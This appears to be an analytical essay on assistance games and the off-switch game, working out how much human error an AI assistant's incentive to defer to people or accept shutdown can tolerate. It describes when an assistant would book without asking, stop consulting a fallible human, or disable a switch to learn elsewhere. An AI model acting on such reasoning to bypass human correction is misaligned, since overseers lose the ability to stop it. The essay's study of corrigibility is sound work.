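# Whether Approximately Rational Humans Suffice for the Safety Benefits of Assistance Games

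## Assistance games and what they assume about people

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system (the assistant) working toward the same goal, which only the person knows. Researchers in AI safety developed the model because people are bad at writing down what they want, and a machine that pursues a badly written objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. In an assistance game, the assistant instead has to infer the objective from what the person does. While it remains unsure, it can gain by asking, listening and letting the person switch it off.

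There is dispute over whether those gains hold for actual people, who misread prices, act on old information and want incompatible things. Advocates of assistance games think being roughly rational is enough, and much of the disagreement is about how irrational a person can be and still count as roughly rational.

### How the game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defined the game and gave it its first name, CIRL. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which an algorithm watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would make the actions sensible. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. The paper argued that the older technique had two faults. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who reaches for coffee every morning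 will try to get coffee for itself, and a robot that only watches an efficient coffee-maker never finds out where the spare supplies are. The paper proposed giving the robot one fixed aim, maximizing the person's reward, and putting both parties in the same game so that the person can teach the robot and the robot can ask questions.

The game has a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function with an unknown part, θ. The symbol θ stands for whatever fixes the person's goal. In a coding task it could be the set of tests that the program should pass, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest. Chance picks θ and the starting state from a probability distribution that both players know. The human then sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step both players see the state, both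 act, and both collect the same reward. They want to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In place of θ the assistant has a probability distribution over its possible values, which the literature calls a belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and this belief. Everything the person has done so far matters to such an assistant only through its effect on the belief, and that effect follows Bayes' rule:

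new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(action | θ)

The last factor, called the human model, is the probability that a person with goal θ would act as this person just did. It represents the assistant's assumption about how a reward function leads to behavior, and nearly every argument over assistance games is ultimately about this assumption.

An example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, shows how much the assistant's model of the human matters. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses a version in which an assistant has to decide whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the booking has a 60 percent chance of being worth +30 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. The assistant proposes the hotel and Alice says no. If the model has her refusing 5 percent of the hotels she would like and 90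 percent of those she would dislike, the probability that she would like this one drops from 60 percent to about 8. If the model has her refusing far more carelessly, turning down 35 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad, the same refusal only lowers the probability to 47 percent, and the booking still has a positive expected value of a little over 3.

The same rule can apply to ordinary conversation. Nobody could list every possible intent in advance, so in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a few sentences about what a user might want and then score how well each fits the conversation so far.

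Developers build today's deployed models through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this pipeline as dominant, and it still appears in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Assistance games remain a research program alongside it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) only recently presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated play.

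### Three benefits and where they come from

Go back to Alice's hotel in its original form, where the assistant regards every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. If the assistant proposes the booking and lets Alice decide, she approves in 60 percent of cases, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The difference, 8, is the deference incentive:

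Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, and p(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. The second term is the best the assistant can do without her, either by acting or by doing nothing. Δ shrinks as the assistant grows surer that Alice will like the hotel. If U ranges from −10 to 90, acting is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ is 0.5. When the assistant is certain whether she would want the booking, asking a perfectly rational Alice adds nothing and Δ is 0.

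The most discussed benefit of assistance games is that the machine may let a human switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually does better by staying on because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine three options: act without consulting the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If the machine aims to maximise the human's reward but does not know what that reward is, the human's attempt to switch it off is evidence that the plan was bad, which gives the machine a reason to allow it. The paper proves that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ, the machine's expected gain from waiting over the better of the other two options, is never negative.

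That calculation applies to orders such as "cancel that" and "take the other hotel" as well as to power switches, so the second benefit is deference to orders and corrections in general. In the assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues built inside Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, the assistant at one point makes the walls of a house too tall. The human breaks one extra block, and the assistant infers the intended height and removes the rest.

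The third benefit is that the assistant has a reason to gather information. A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does next and the improvement would justify the time the user spends answering. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed a procedure based on this idea that simulates the answers a user might give, computes how well the assistant would do after each, and asks only if the average result is better than acting immediately. An assistant that is certain of the goal would have no reason to ask about it. Without such a procedure, more reasoning does not seem to make models ask more questions. In the same experiments, ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

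But an assistant can learn from a person without deferring to her. Deferring means letting her decide, whereas an assistant that only learns will update on her answer and then do whatever now looks best, which may be what it was going to do anyway. With the careless Alice above, such an assistant would update correctly on her refusal and still book the hotel. Neth makes this point against the original analysis, which compared the assistant's incentive to defer with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

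All three benefits need the person's behavior to carry information about her reward. If a coin flip replaced Alice's answer, asking would be worth 5, half of what the assistant gets by booking outright. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning, which switches the machine off just as well but strikes regardless of whether the plan was good, so the machine has every reason to put up a lightning rod. The benefits therefore require an assumption about people as well as uncertainty about the reward.

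### What "approximately rational" can mean

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human is "approximately rational", in the sense that she acts, "at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function". (In a one-shot game like this, a utility function is the same thing as a reward function.) This means assuming both that she has a utility function and that her choices tend toward what it favors. People can fall short of these assumptions in at least five ways, which affect the assistant's calculation quite differently.

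The one that researchers model most often is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option, and her mistakes get rarer as they get more expensive. In the off-switch game she lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the noise level. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. With β = 10, Alice wrongly refuses a hotel worth 5 to her about 38 percent of the time, but one worth 50 less than 1 percent of the time. With more than two options, she picks each with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). (Many papers put β on the other side. For Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, it multiplies the value, so that large means rational.) The formula is convenient, and it is also kind to the people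 it describes, because it makes the mistakes that matter most the least likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered it as a very simple kind of suboptimality and no more. A year later *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called assumptions of this type typically unrealistic and extended the analysis to arbitrary patterns of irrationality.

A constant-rate error, by contrast, does not become less likely as the stakes rise. Alice gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whether the hotel is worth 5 or 50. Neth has in mind an assistant that mishears "yes" as "no" over a bad line, and also people who lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A better microphone would fix the mishearing, but self-deception is harder to fix through engineering.

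Both of these are random, so an assistant could average them out over many hotels, but it could not do the same with a systematic bias. Suppose Alice compares nightly rates and never counts the taxi fare, so she keeps turning down central hotels that would have saved her money. After a hundred refusals, an assistant that doesn't allow for this habit will be confident and wrong about where she likes to stay, while one that already does can correct for it almost completely.

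A person who reasons faultlessly may still lack knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a person knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, but only the assistant knows which version some code will work on. The example shows that an optimal assistant sometimes does not wait for approval even when the human is rational. People can also lack knowledge of their own reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) deals with a human who finds out what she likes only by trying it. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, its first author compares this to how most of us find out whether we like durian or cilantro, and calls it "very weird" that people in the original game know their reward function from the start.

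Incoherence is the most fundamental problem. If Alice prefers the quiet hotel to the central one, the central one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the quiet one, no assignment of numbers to the three hotels reproduces her preferences. An assistant that applies Bayes' rule will still form a belief about her reward function, because it can only consider hypotheses in which she has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values cannot be measured against each other.

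Researchers have not agreed on how to model human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier treatment that modelled the irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility, which seems to describe few, if any, real people.

### Erring people and misread people

The way a person errs varies independently of whether the assistant's human model allows for those errors. An assistant can fairly easily help a badly biased person if it knows the bias, but helping even a perfectly rational person can be impossible if the assistant misinterprets her behavior.

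Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case in which a robot misreads a rational person. A human and a robot are building one of two possible shapes out of blocks, and the robot interprets each move as if the human were working alone. Placing a block at the side is sensible for either shape, so the robot learns little from it. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, then at a certain point in the construction no human move can stop it from finishing that shape. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the robot's model still leaves out the possibility that someone places a block to signal which shape they want.

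The human and the assistant can also both be mistaken. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, assistance improved results for most of the simulated humans who were still learning their own preferences. But when the assistant treated the learning as random noise around settled preferences, the result could be worse than no assistance. This is a case of misspecification, in which the assistant's assumptions are wrong and it makes no allowance for the error. More data from the same person does not reliably fix the problem, because any behavior can reflect a preference, a bias or a mixture of the two, and observation cannot separate them without further assumptions. Laidlaw and colleagues count the need for an accurate human model among the main reasons assistance games had been confined to toy problems.

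### Permission and protection

A positive Δ means that, by the assistant's own calculation, it does better to let the human decide. It does not measure how well she will decide. The arrangement protects her only as far as her power to intervene prevents harm, and that protection can be poor even when Δ is positive.

Suppose that Alice, with the range of −40 to 60, gives the wrong answer one time in five regardless of the stakes, and that the assistant knows this. Asking her is now worth 12.8, down from 18 but still more than the 10 from acting without asking, so the assistant asks. She still approves one in five of the hotels she would dislike. That may be tolerable for a hotel. But if the action is irreversible, an off switch is a weak safeguard when its owner fails to press it in a fifth of the cases where she should, even if the assistant never interferes with it. Neth treats the ability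 to switch an AI system off as a minimal requirement for preventing harm and says that it is not enough for good outcomes.

Seeking a person's permission can also be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has a good enough estimate of what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to recognize a fault in its driving or respond to one sensibly. The toddler is safer if the car does not defer to her, provided its assessments of her and the road are correct.

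## How much random error the incentive to accept shutdown can bear

The toddler is an extreme case, since most people judge hotels far better than a toddler judges driving. We can use the off-switch game to calculate how good a person's judgment has to be before an assistant gains by letting them decide.

### The game with a rational human

The game has a single round. Acting on the plan yields U, the plan's value to the human, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields U if she approves and 0 if she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the game as an abstract model, like the prisoner's dilemma, of more complex situations with many people and machines.

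As before, p(U) is the chance that she approves, and the deference incentive is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Let G be the probability that she would like the plan's outcome times the average gain, and let L be the probability that she would dislike it times the average loss. The plan's expected value is then G − L. In Neth's version of Alice's hotel, the assistant regards every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely. There is a 90 percent chance that she would like the hotel, with an average gain of 45, and a 10 percent chance that she would dislike it, with an average loss of 5. So G is 40.5, L is 0.5, and booking outright is worth 40.

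A rational Alice approves every good hotel and refuses every bad one. Waiting is worth G, because the bad hotels drop out, and so

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

which is 0.5 for this hotel. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. G and L are never negative, so neither is Δ, and Δ is above zero whenever the assistant gives some probability to gains and some to losses. An assistant that is 99.9 percent sure of its plan still gains a little by asking. The theorem does need her to know U.

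Acting and waiting differ only in the cases where Alice says no. For an assistant that would otherwise act, Δ therefore also equals

Δ = −P(no) × E[U | no]

The assistant gains from waiting if Alice's refusal would convince it that the plan was bad. Her refusal always would if she is rational, but it might not if she makes mistakes.

An assistant that is already certain of U has the least incentive to wait for Alice's decision, because her decision cannot improve on what it would do anyway. Suppose it is sure that the hotel is worth exactly 40 to her. If she is rational, she will approve, so waiting and booking immediately are both worth 40. If she refuses by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only 39.6, and the assistant does better to book immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that when the assistant is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the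 human is rational. (The formula in their proof has its two cases swapped, but the result is correct.)

### Mistakes at a constant rate

Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. She approves a share 1 − ε of the good hotels and a share ε of the bad ones, so waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Subtracting the better alternative gives

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L)

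The incentive falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

ε = min(G, L) / (G + L)

G + L is the average size of the stakes, E|U|. For the hotel, the limit on Alice's error rate is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent, as Neth reports. If Alice errs 2 percent of the time, she is therefore too unreliable for this assistant to consult.

The limit is so low because good hotels are nine times as common as bad ones and each matters nine times as much. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 9,000 are for hotels she would like. At the limit, she wrongly refuses 110 of these, losing about 4,940 in total, and correctly refuses 988 of the 1,000 bad hotels, saving about 4,940. If she made mistakes more often, her refusals would do more harm than good.

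Neth adds that the same kind of example works for any error rate above zero if the assistant is confident enough. If the assistant regards all values from −a to b as equally likely, the limit on the error rate is a²/(a² + b²), at least when b is larger than a. For the original range of −40 to 60, the limit is 31 percent. For a range of −1 to 99, which leaves a 1 percent chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, it is about 0.01 percent.

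Δ declines smoothly with ε, but the assistant's behavior changes abruptly when ε passes 1.2 percent. Just below that threshold it proposes every hotel of this kind, and just above it the assistant books them all without asking. By the assistant's calculation both policies are worth about 40, but Alice now ends up in a hotel she dislikes once in ten times, up from about once in 820. In exchange, she no longer misses the 1 percent or so of proposals that were good but that she would have refused by mistake.

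### Mistakes that get rarer as the stakes rise

A noisily rational Alice errs mostly about hotels that hardly matter to her. Compared with a rational Alice, she loses on average

E[ |U| / (1 + exp(|U|/β)) ]

which is the size of the stakes times the probability that she gets the decision wrong. While β is small, this loss is about 0.0164 × β² for the hotel. It grows with the square because a larger β does two things at once: it widens the range of values over which she is prone to err, and it makes the typical mistake within that range more expensive. Doubling β from 1 to 2 raises the loss from 0.016 to 0.064. Doubling it again raises the loss to 0.22, a little less than fourfold, because no hotel in the range is worse than −10.

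The loss reaches 0.5 and cancels the incentive when β is about 6.6. At that point Alice gives the wrong answer for 7.9 percent of hotels, more than six times the constant error rate the same assistant would tolerate. She wrongly refuses about 5 percent of the good hotels, mostly ones worth less than 20 to her. She also approves about a third of the bad ones, so the assistant can still have a reason to ask her even when she is a rather poor safeguard.

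How often she errs matters much less than which decisions she gets wrong. With β at 1, she errs on 1.4 percent of hotels and loses 0.016. If she erred at the same rate but regardless of the stakes, she would lose 0.57, and the assistant would stop asking her.

The following table repeats both calculations for a less confident and a more confident assistant.

| Values the assistant considers equally likely | Δ with a rational human | Highest tolerable constant error rate | Highest tolerable β | Overall error rate at that β |
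|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% | 43 | 36% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 6.6 | 7.9% |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 0.01% | 0.66 | 0.8% |

In the lower two rows, the tolerable β is about two-thirds of the worst possible loss, so cutting that loss to a tenth also cuts the tolerable β to about a tenth. The tolerable rate of constant-rate mistakes falls further, to about a hundredth of its previous value. In the top row, the two kinds of error hardly differ, because at a β of 43 most of the possible values are so small relative to the noise that Alice is often guessing.

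Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a case where the human overrules what the assistant would have done by itself. The first term is the expected gain from corrections being related to U, where p′(U) is the slope of the approval curve, or how quickly her probability of approving rises as the plan improves. The second term is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to U, as lightning strikes are. The formula follows from the identity E[U × p(U)] = μE[p(U)] + σ²E[p′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed.

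If we replace the hotel's flat range with a normal belief that has the same mean (40) and standard deviation (about 29), we can calculate both terms. A rational Alice's approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average slope is the density of the belief at that point, and the first term is 4.4. She would overrule the assistant 8.3 percent of the time, so the second term is 3.3 and Δ is 1.1. If she decided by tossing a coin, the slope would be zero, she would overrule the assistant half the time, and Δ would be −20.

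With a noisily rational human and a normal belief, the condition for waiting to be worthwhile becomes very simple:

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

At the noise level where asking stops helping, the helpful and harmful refusals are symmetric and cancel exactly. If the assistant's mean estimate of the action's value is zero, it is indifferent between acting and doing nothing, and it gains by asking however noisy the human is. Doubling the mean halves that noise level, and halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter.

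Random error thus reduces the incentive gradually as long as the assistant is seriously undecided, and even more slowly if the person's mistakes fall on low-stakes decisions. If the assistant is confident, the incentive is small to begin with, and a small rise in the error rate can move the assistant from always asking to never asking.

One remedy is to build assistants that are less confident, but this can also make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on a simulated population of customers who each give a noisy estimate of what the action is worth to them. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Inflating its uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and this trade-off became steeper as the assistant had more actions to choose from. They conclude that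 an assistant will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

### Other beliefs and other patterns of error

The assistant has an incentive to ask up to a β of 10.4 if the hotel's value is normally distributed, but only up to 6.6 if it is uniformly distributed with the same mean and variance. The normal distribution includes a tail of terrible hotels that the uniform distribution, which runs from −10 to 90, leaves out, and the chance of a terrible hotel is a reason to ask. Mean and variance are therefore not enough to predict what an assistant will do.

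*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows any belief at all. It reduces the game to five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of the two cases. Call the last two r₊ and r₋. Waiting is worth r₊ × G − (1 − r₋) × L, and acting beats waiting if

(1 − r₊) × G > r₋ × L

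that is, if the good plans she would wrongly refuse outweigh the bad plans she would rightly stop. Setting both accuracies to 1 − ε brings back the 1.2 percent, and setting them apart describes a human biased toward yes or toward no.

This condition follows from the paper's proof but differs from the printed one. The main theorem has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋. Under the printed corollary, the assistant prefers acting when a sum of two terms exceeds zero, but neither term can be positive. If the corollary were correct, no assistant would ever prefer to act, including the car in the toddler example.

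The paper's claim to give a complete account of arbitrary patterns of irrationality is also too strong. Five numbers are enough only if the human's accuracy does not depend on how much is at stake. At a β of 6.6, a noisily rational Alice correctly accepts about 95 percent of the good hotels and correctly refuses about 67 percent of the bad ones. With these rates, the formula gives a Δ of −1.7, but the true value is 0. The formula treats each wrongly refused hotel as a loss of 45, the average for good hotels, although most of the good hotels she refuses are worth far less. Weighting each mistake by the value it loses would correct this.

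To keep the analysis within standard game theory, the paper treats a human's mistake as the rational choice of a player whose utility function has changed sign on that occasion. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, repeat the objection that real people do not minimize their own utility. The objection has little force here because the human has only two options, so any mistake is a choice of the worse one. It would matter if she had three or more, since people who miss the best option seldom pick the worst.

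### An assistant that learns its belief from choices

So far the assistant's belief has been taken as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an earlier paper by the same three authors, adds a stage in which the assistant forms it. The human first sends a message consisting of choices she has made between pairs of options. The assistant estimates her utility function from these choices and then acts, does nothing or defers. Her choices are noisy because a normally distributed random error distorts how she values each option, so she mostly confuses options of similar value.

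The results depend on whether the human errs and whether the assistant is uncertain. If she is rational, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain assistant and at least ties with the best alternative for a certain one. If she errs, deferring is never optimal for a certain assistant. For an uncertain one, it depends on the balance between her errors and the assistant's uncertainty, much as in the calculations above.

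This was checked in 1,000 simulations. Each drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy choices from it and computed the assistant's best move. One version of the assistant kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty with approximations of varying quality and made similar decisions to one another.

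The failure of the first version follows from the theorem. An assistant with a single estimate sees no chance that its plan is a mistake, but it knows that the human makes mistakes, so it expects that asking her can only make things worse. (If it ignored her errors as well, asking and acting would tie again.) The simulations of the other three versions are more informative, because they suggest that a rough measure of uncertainty is enough. But in all of them, the assistant's assumptions about the human's noise and the range of possible utility functions were true. The paper describes it as unlikely that both sides would share a correct prior in a real application.

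The paper also considers communication that lowers the human's payoff. Any reduction breaks the tie between acting and asking, so an assistant that is certain of U never asks, even if the human is rational. In the hotel example, asking a rational Alice is worthwhile only if the question lowers her payoff by less than 0.5. The paper advises people who want to keep an off switch to avoid penalizing the machine for sending messages.

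The way preferences are collected can also make people look noisy. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person who cares about two things and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If a form makes her choose, she weighs them on the spot, and the weights vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose a hotel is 30 better for comfort and 20 worse for economy, and the weight she gives comfort averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She books whenever that weight is above 0.4, which is about 84 percent of the time. If both numbers were ten times as large, the cutoff would still be 0.4 and she would still refuse 16 percent of the time. Her reversals therefore behave like constant-rate errors, the kind that a confident assistant tolerates least.

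The paper identifies this flaw in the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where annotators must choose one of two answers. It proposes letting people reply that they cannot compare the options. For a rational person with several values, this restores part of the original theorem, in that no other move is clearly better than deferring. But another move may not be clearly worse either, and then the theorem does not settle whether the assistant should defer.

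### Whether an assistant should ask an unreliable human

The natural defense of assistance games is that an assistant is right not to consult an unreliable person, as with the car and the toddler. The same logic applies to an Alice who errs 2 percent of the time. If she refuses the hotel, there is still about a 16 percent chance that she would like it. The booking would be worth 45 on average if she liked it and −5 if she didn't, so its expected value after her refusal is 2.8. If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, Alice does better on average when it books anyway.

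Neth accepts that this is rational in a sense, but replies that it makes safety depend on the assistant's prior, the belief it starts with. If Alice is rational, the assistant asks her under any belief that allows for both gains and losses, which protects her against a bad prior. She loses that protection if she is fallible. Suppose the accurate range for hotels of this kind is −40 to 60, but the designers gave the assistant −10 to 90. If she errs 2 percent of the time, asking her is really worth 17.5 and booking outright is worth 10. The assistant still books outright, which leaves her 7.5 worse off on average, and nothing in its own calculation looks wrong. Assistance games were supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but Neth thinks that writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard.

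His most serious example comes from Russell. An assistant has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and it is confident enough to go ahead without asking. This happens if its prior gives the disaster too little weight, which is the sort of error designers would most need a human to catch. High stakes alone would not stop the assistant from asking. If it gave a 1 percent probability to a loss of 1,000 and a 99 percent probability to a gain of 45, L would be 10, and it would still consult people who erred as much as 18 percent of the time.

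The size of the practical problem is less clear. Neth argues that a single failure to defer could do irreversible damage, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. Both points seem right, and together they rule out a guarantee. But his 1.2 percent figure comes from errors that do not depend on the stakes. How often a real assistant would decline to ask depends on how much people's errors shrink as the stakes rise and on how confident the assistant is, neither of which Neth measures.

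Could the value of information rescue the guarantee? The theorem on free information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared with their own, comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967. Suppose an agent can find out which of several possibilities E is true before it picks an option f. Good showed that

Σ P(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where each maximum is over the available options and the sum is over the possibilities. The agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, so free information cannot make it expect to do worse.

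Deferring takes away this freedom. In Neth's example, with an error rate of 2 percent, deferring to Alice is worth 39.7, but hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40. The assistant loses nothing by listening, because it will book regardless of her answer. Listening is worth more than deferring only when the error rate is above the 1.2 percent limit. Below it, a refusal changes the assistant's mind, so an assistant that only listened would obey her anyway. Neth calls an incentive to listen "cold comfort" if the assistant may then ignore the answer.

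He also doubts that every AI system would value information. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. An agent that uses a range of probabilities because it lacks the information to settle on one may also turn down free evidence. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent that sees any chance of updating incorrectly can sometimes rationally refuse information. These objections would apply even if Alice never made a mistake. They show that the guarantee can fail but give little idea of how often it would. One criticism of this sort is that AI systems should use sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that this criticism conflates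 two issues, whether the machine learns with imprecise probabilities and whether it represents a person's preferences as imprecise.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, draws attention to a further condition for deference that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. An assistant with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The person's past behavior is one such source. In repeated play, an assistant that has watched Alice choose enough hotels may become too confident to ask her about the next one.

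## Known biases and gaps in human knowledge

So far Alice has erred at random, but many human errors are predictable. Some people need a lot of persuading to agree to anything, and others find it hard to say no. If the assistant knows Alice's habit exactly, a predictable error weakens the deference incentive no more than a random error that harms her equally. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90 to her, asking is worthwhile as long as her mistakes lose her less than 0.5 on average, whatever causes them. The cause still affects how well she protects herself and what the assistant can learn from her.

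### Picky and lenient humans

Suppose Alice refuses every hotel worth less than b to her, where b is above zero. Perhaps she dislikes changing her plans and regrets it later. She approves only hotels worth between b and 90, so

Δ = 0.5 − 0.005b²

The incentive reaches zero at b = 10, where Alice wrongly refuses a tenth of all hotels. That is more mistakes than the assistant would tolerate if she were noisily rational, because every hotel she misjudges here is worth less than 10.

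After a refusal, the assistant knows that the hotel is worth between −10 and b, or (b − 10)/2 on average. If b is below 10, that average is negative and her refusal is a good reason not to book. If b is 20, the average is +5, and an assistant that knows how picky she is does better to book anyway. For any flat range with a positive average, her refusal is a good reason not to book as long as b is smaller than the worst possible loss. That limit is 40 for the range from −40 to 60, but only 1 for the range from −1 to 99.

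Now suppose that she is lenient and approves every hotel worth more than −c. The formula is still Δ = 0.5 − 0.005c², but only up to c = 10, where Δ reaches zero. From there on, she approves every hotel and never presses the switch, so asking her has the same result as booking outright, and Δ stays at zero. At c = 9, the assistant still gains about 0.1 by asking, although she approves nine in ten of the hotels she would dislike.

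The table compares these habits with the random errors, each at the point where the incentive reaches zero.

| Alice's habit when Δ reaches zero | Hotels she misjudges | Bad hotels she would stop if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Errs at a constant rate | 1.2% | 99% |
| Errs less as the stakes rise (β = 6.6) | 7.9% | 67% |
| Refuses anything worth less than 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Approves anything worth more than −10 | 10% | 0% |

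The assistant is about to stop consulting the picky Alice, even though she would reject every bad hotel. It never has a reason to bypass the lenient Alice, who rejects none of them.

Which habit threatens the incentive depends on what the assistant would do by itself. If the range ran from −90 to 10, the assistant would leave the hotel unbooked by default. It would then stop consulting a lenient Alice once c passed 10, but a picky Alice could never push Δ below zero. In general, a bias toward the assistant's default can remove a person's influence without giving the assistant a reason to bypass her.

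### When a refusal is good news

A bias does more damage if approval becomes less likely as the plan gets better. Suppose Alice suspects fraud when an offer looks attractive, so her chance of approving falls linearly from 100 percent for a hotel worth −10 to zero for one worth 90. Asking her is then worth 11.7, compared with 20 for tossing a coin and 40 for booking outright, so Δ is −28.3. On average, the hotels she refuses are worth 57 and the ones she approves are worth 23.

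Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover this case for normally distributed beliefs, where Δ is negative whenever the approval curve slopes downward on average. A similar formula holds for any belief:

Δ = Cov(p(U), U) − |E[U]| × P(correction)

The covariance measures whether approval and value rise and fall together. If approval never rises with value, neither the covariance nor Δ can be positive.

When the belief is not normally distributed, a negative average slope does not guarantee a negative Δ. If the belief is uniform over a range, the average slope depends only on Alice's decisions at the two ends. Suppose hotels are worth between −40 and 60, and Alice judges them correctly except that she refuses those worth more than 59 and approves those worth less than −39. The average slope is negative, but Δ is still about 7.

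If Alice gives the wrong answer about every hotel in the range from −40 to 60, an assistant that knows this can learn as much from her answers as from correct ones, but it has no reason to defer to her. Doing the opposite of what she says is worth 18, the same as obeying a rational Alice, while obeying the reversed Alice is worth −8. As the assistant understands her better, it can serve her better and has less reason to let her decide.

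### What a known bias reveals

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much an assistant can learn from a biased person. They used simulated people because an experimenter cannot give a real person one chosen bias or look up that person's true reward function.

Chan and colleagues' simulations start from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning ahead. Under this rule, the value of a situation is the highest expected total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers. They changed one part of the rule at a time to produce eight kinds of biased planner. One chooses noisily. Two misjudge the odds, one by expecting good or bad outcomes too often and the other by misjudging how much control it has over events. One weighs losses and gains differently, one gives more weight to the best moment of an experience than to its total, and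 three undervalue the future in different ways.

The planners acted in three environments: 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states each, a small grid of slippery ice with holes and rewards, and a driving simulation in which a car merges between two others. The assistant watched and updated its belief about the reward function, using the correct model of the planner's bias. Chan and colleagues scored the assistant by the final probability it gave to the true reward function.

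In the random problems, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the assistant learned more from 30 steps of behavior than it did from a rational planner. The exception was the planner that weighs losses and gains differently. Strong optimism was the most informative. But this comparison uses each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made learning harder. The result shows that a known bias can help an assistant learn, but not how often real biases do.

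Bias can make a person's reward function easier to infer, because rational behavior is often the same for many different reward functions. On the icy grid, a rational walker goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted walker takes the nearby reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from her route whether it is.

The driving simulation had four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The assistant started by giving each a probability of 25 percent. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the assistant's typical probability for the true reward function stayed at 25 percent. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front while the others merged,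 and the typical probability rose to about 50 percent.

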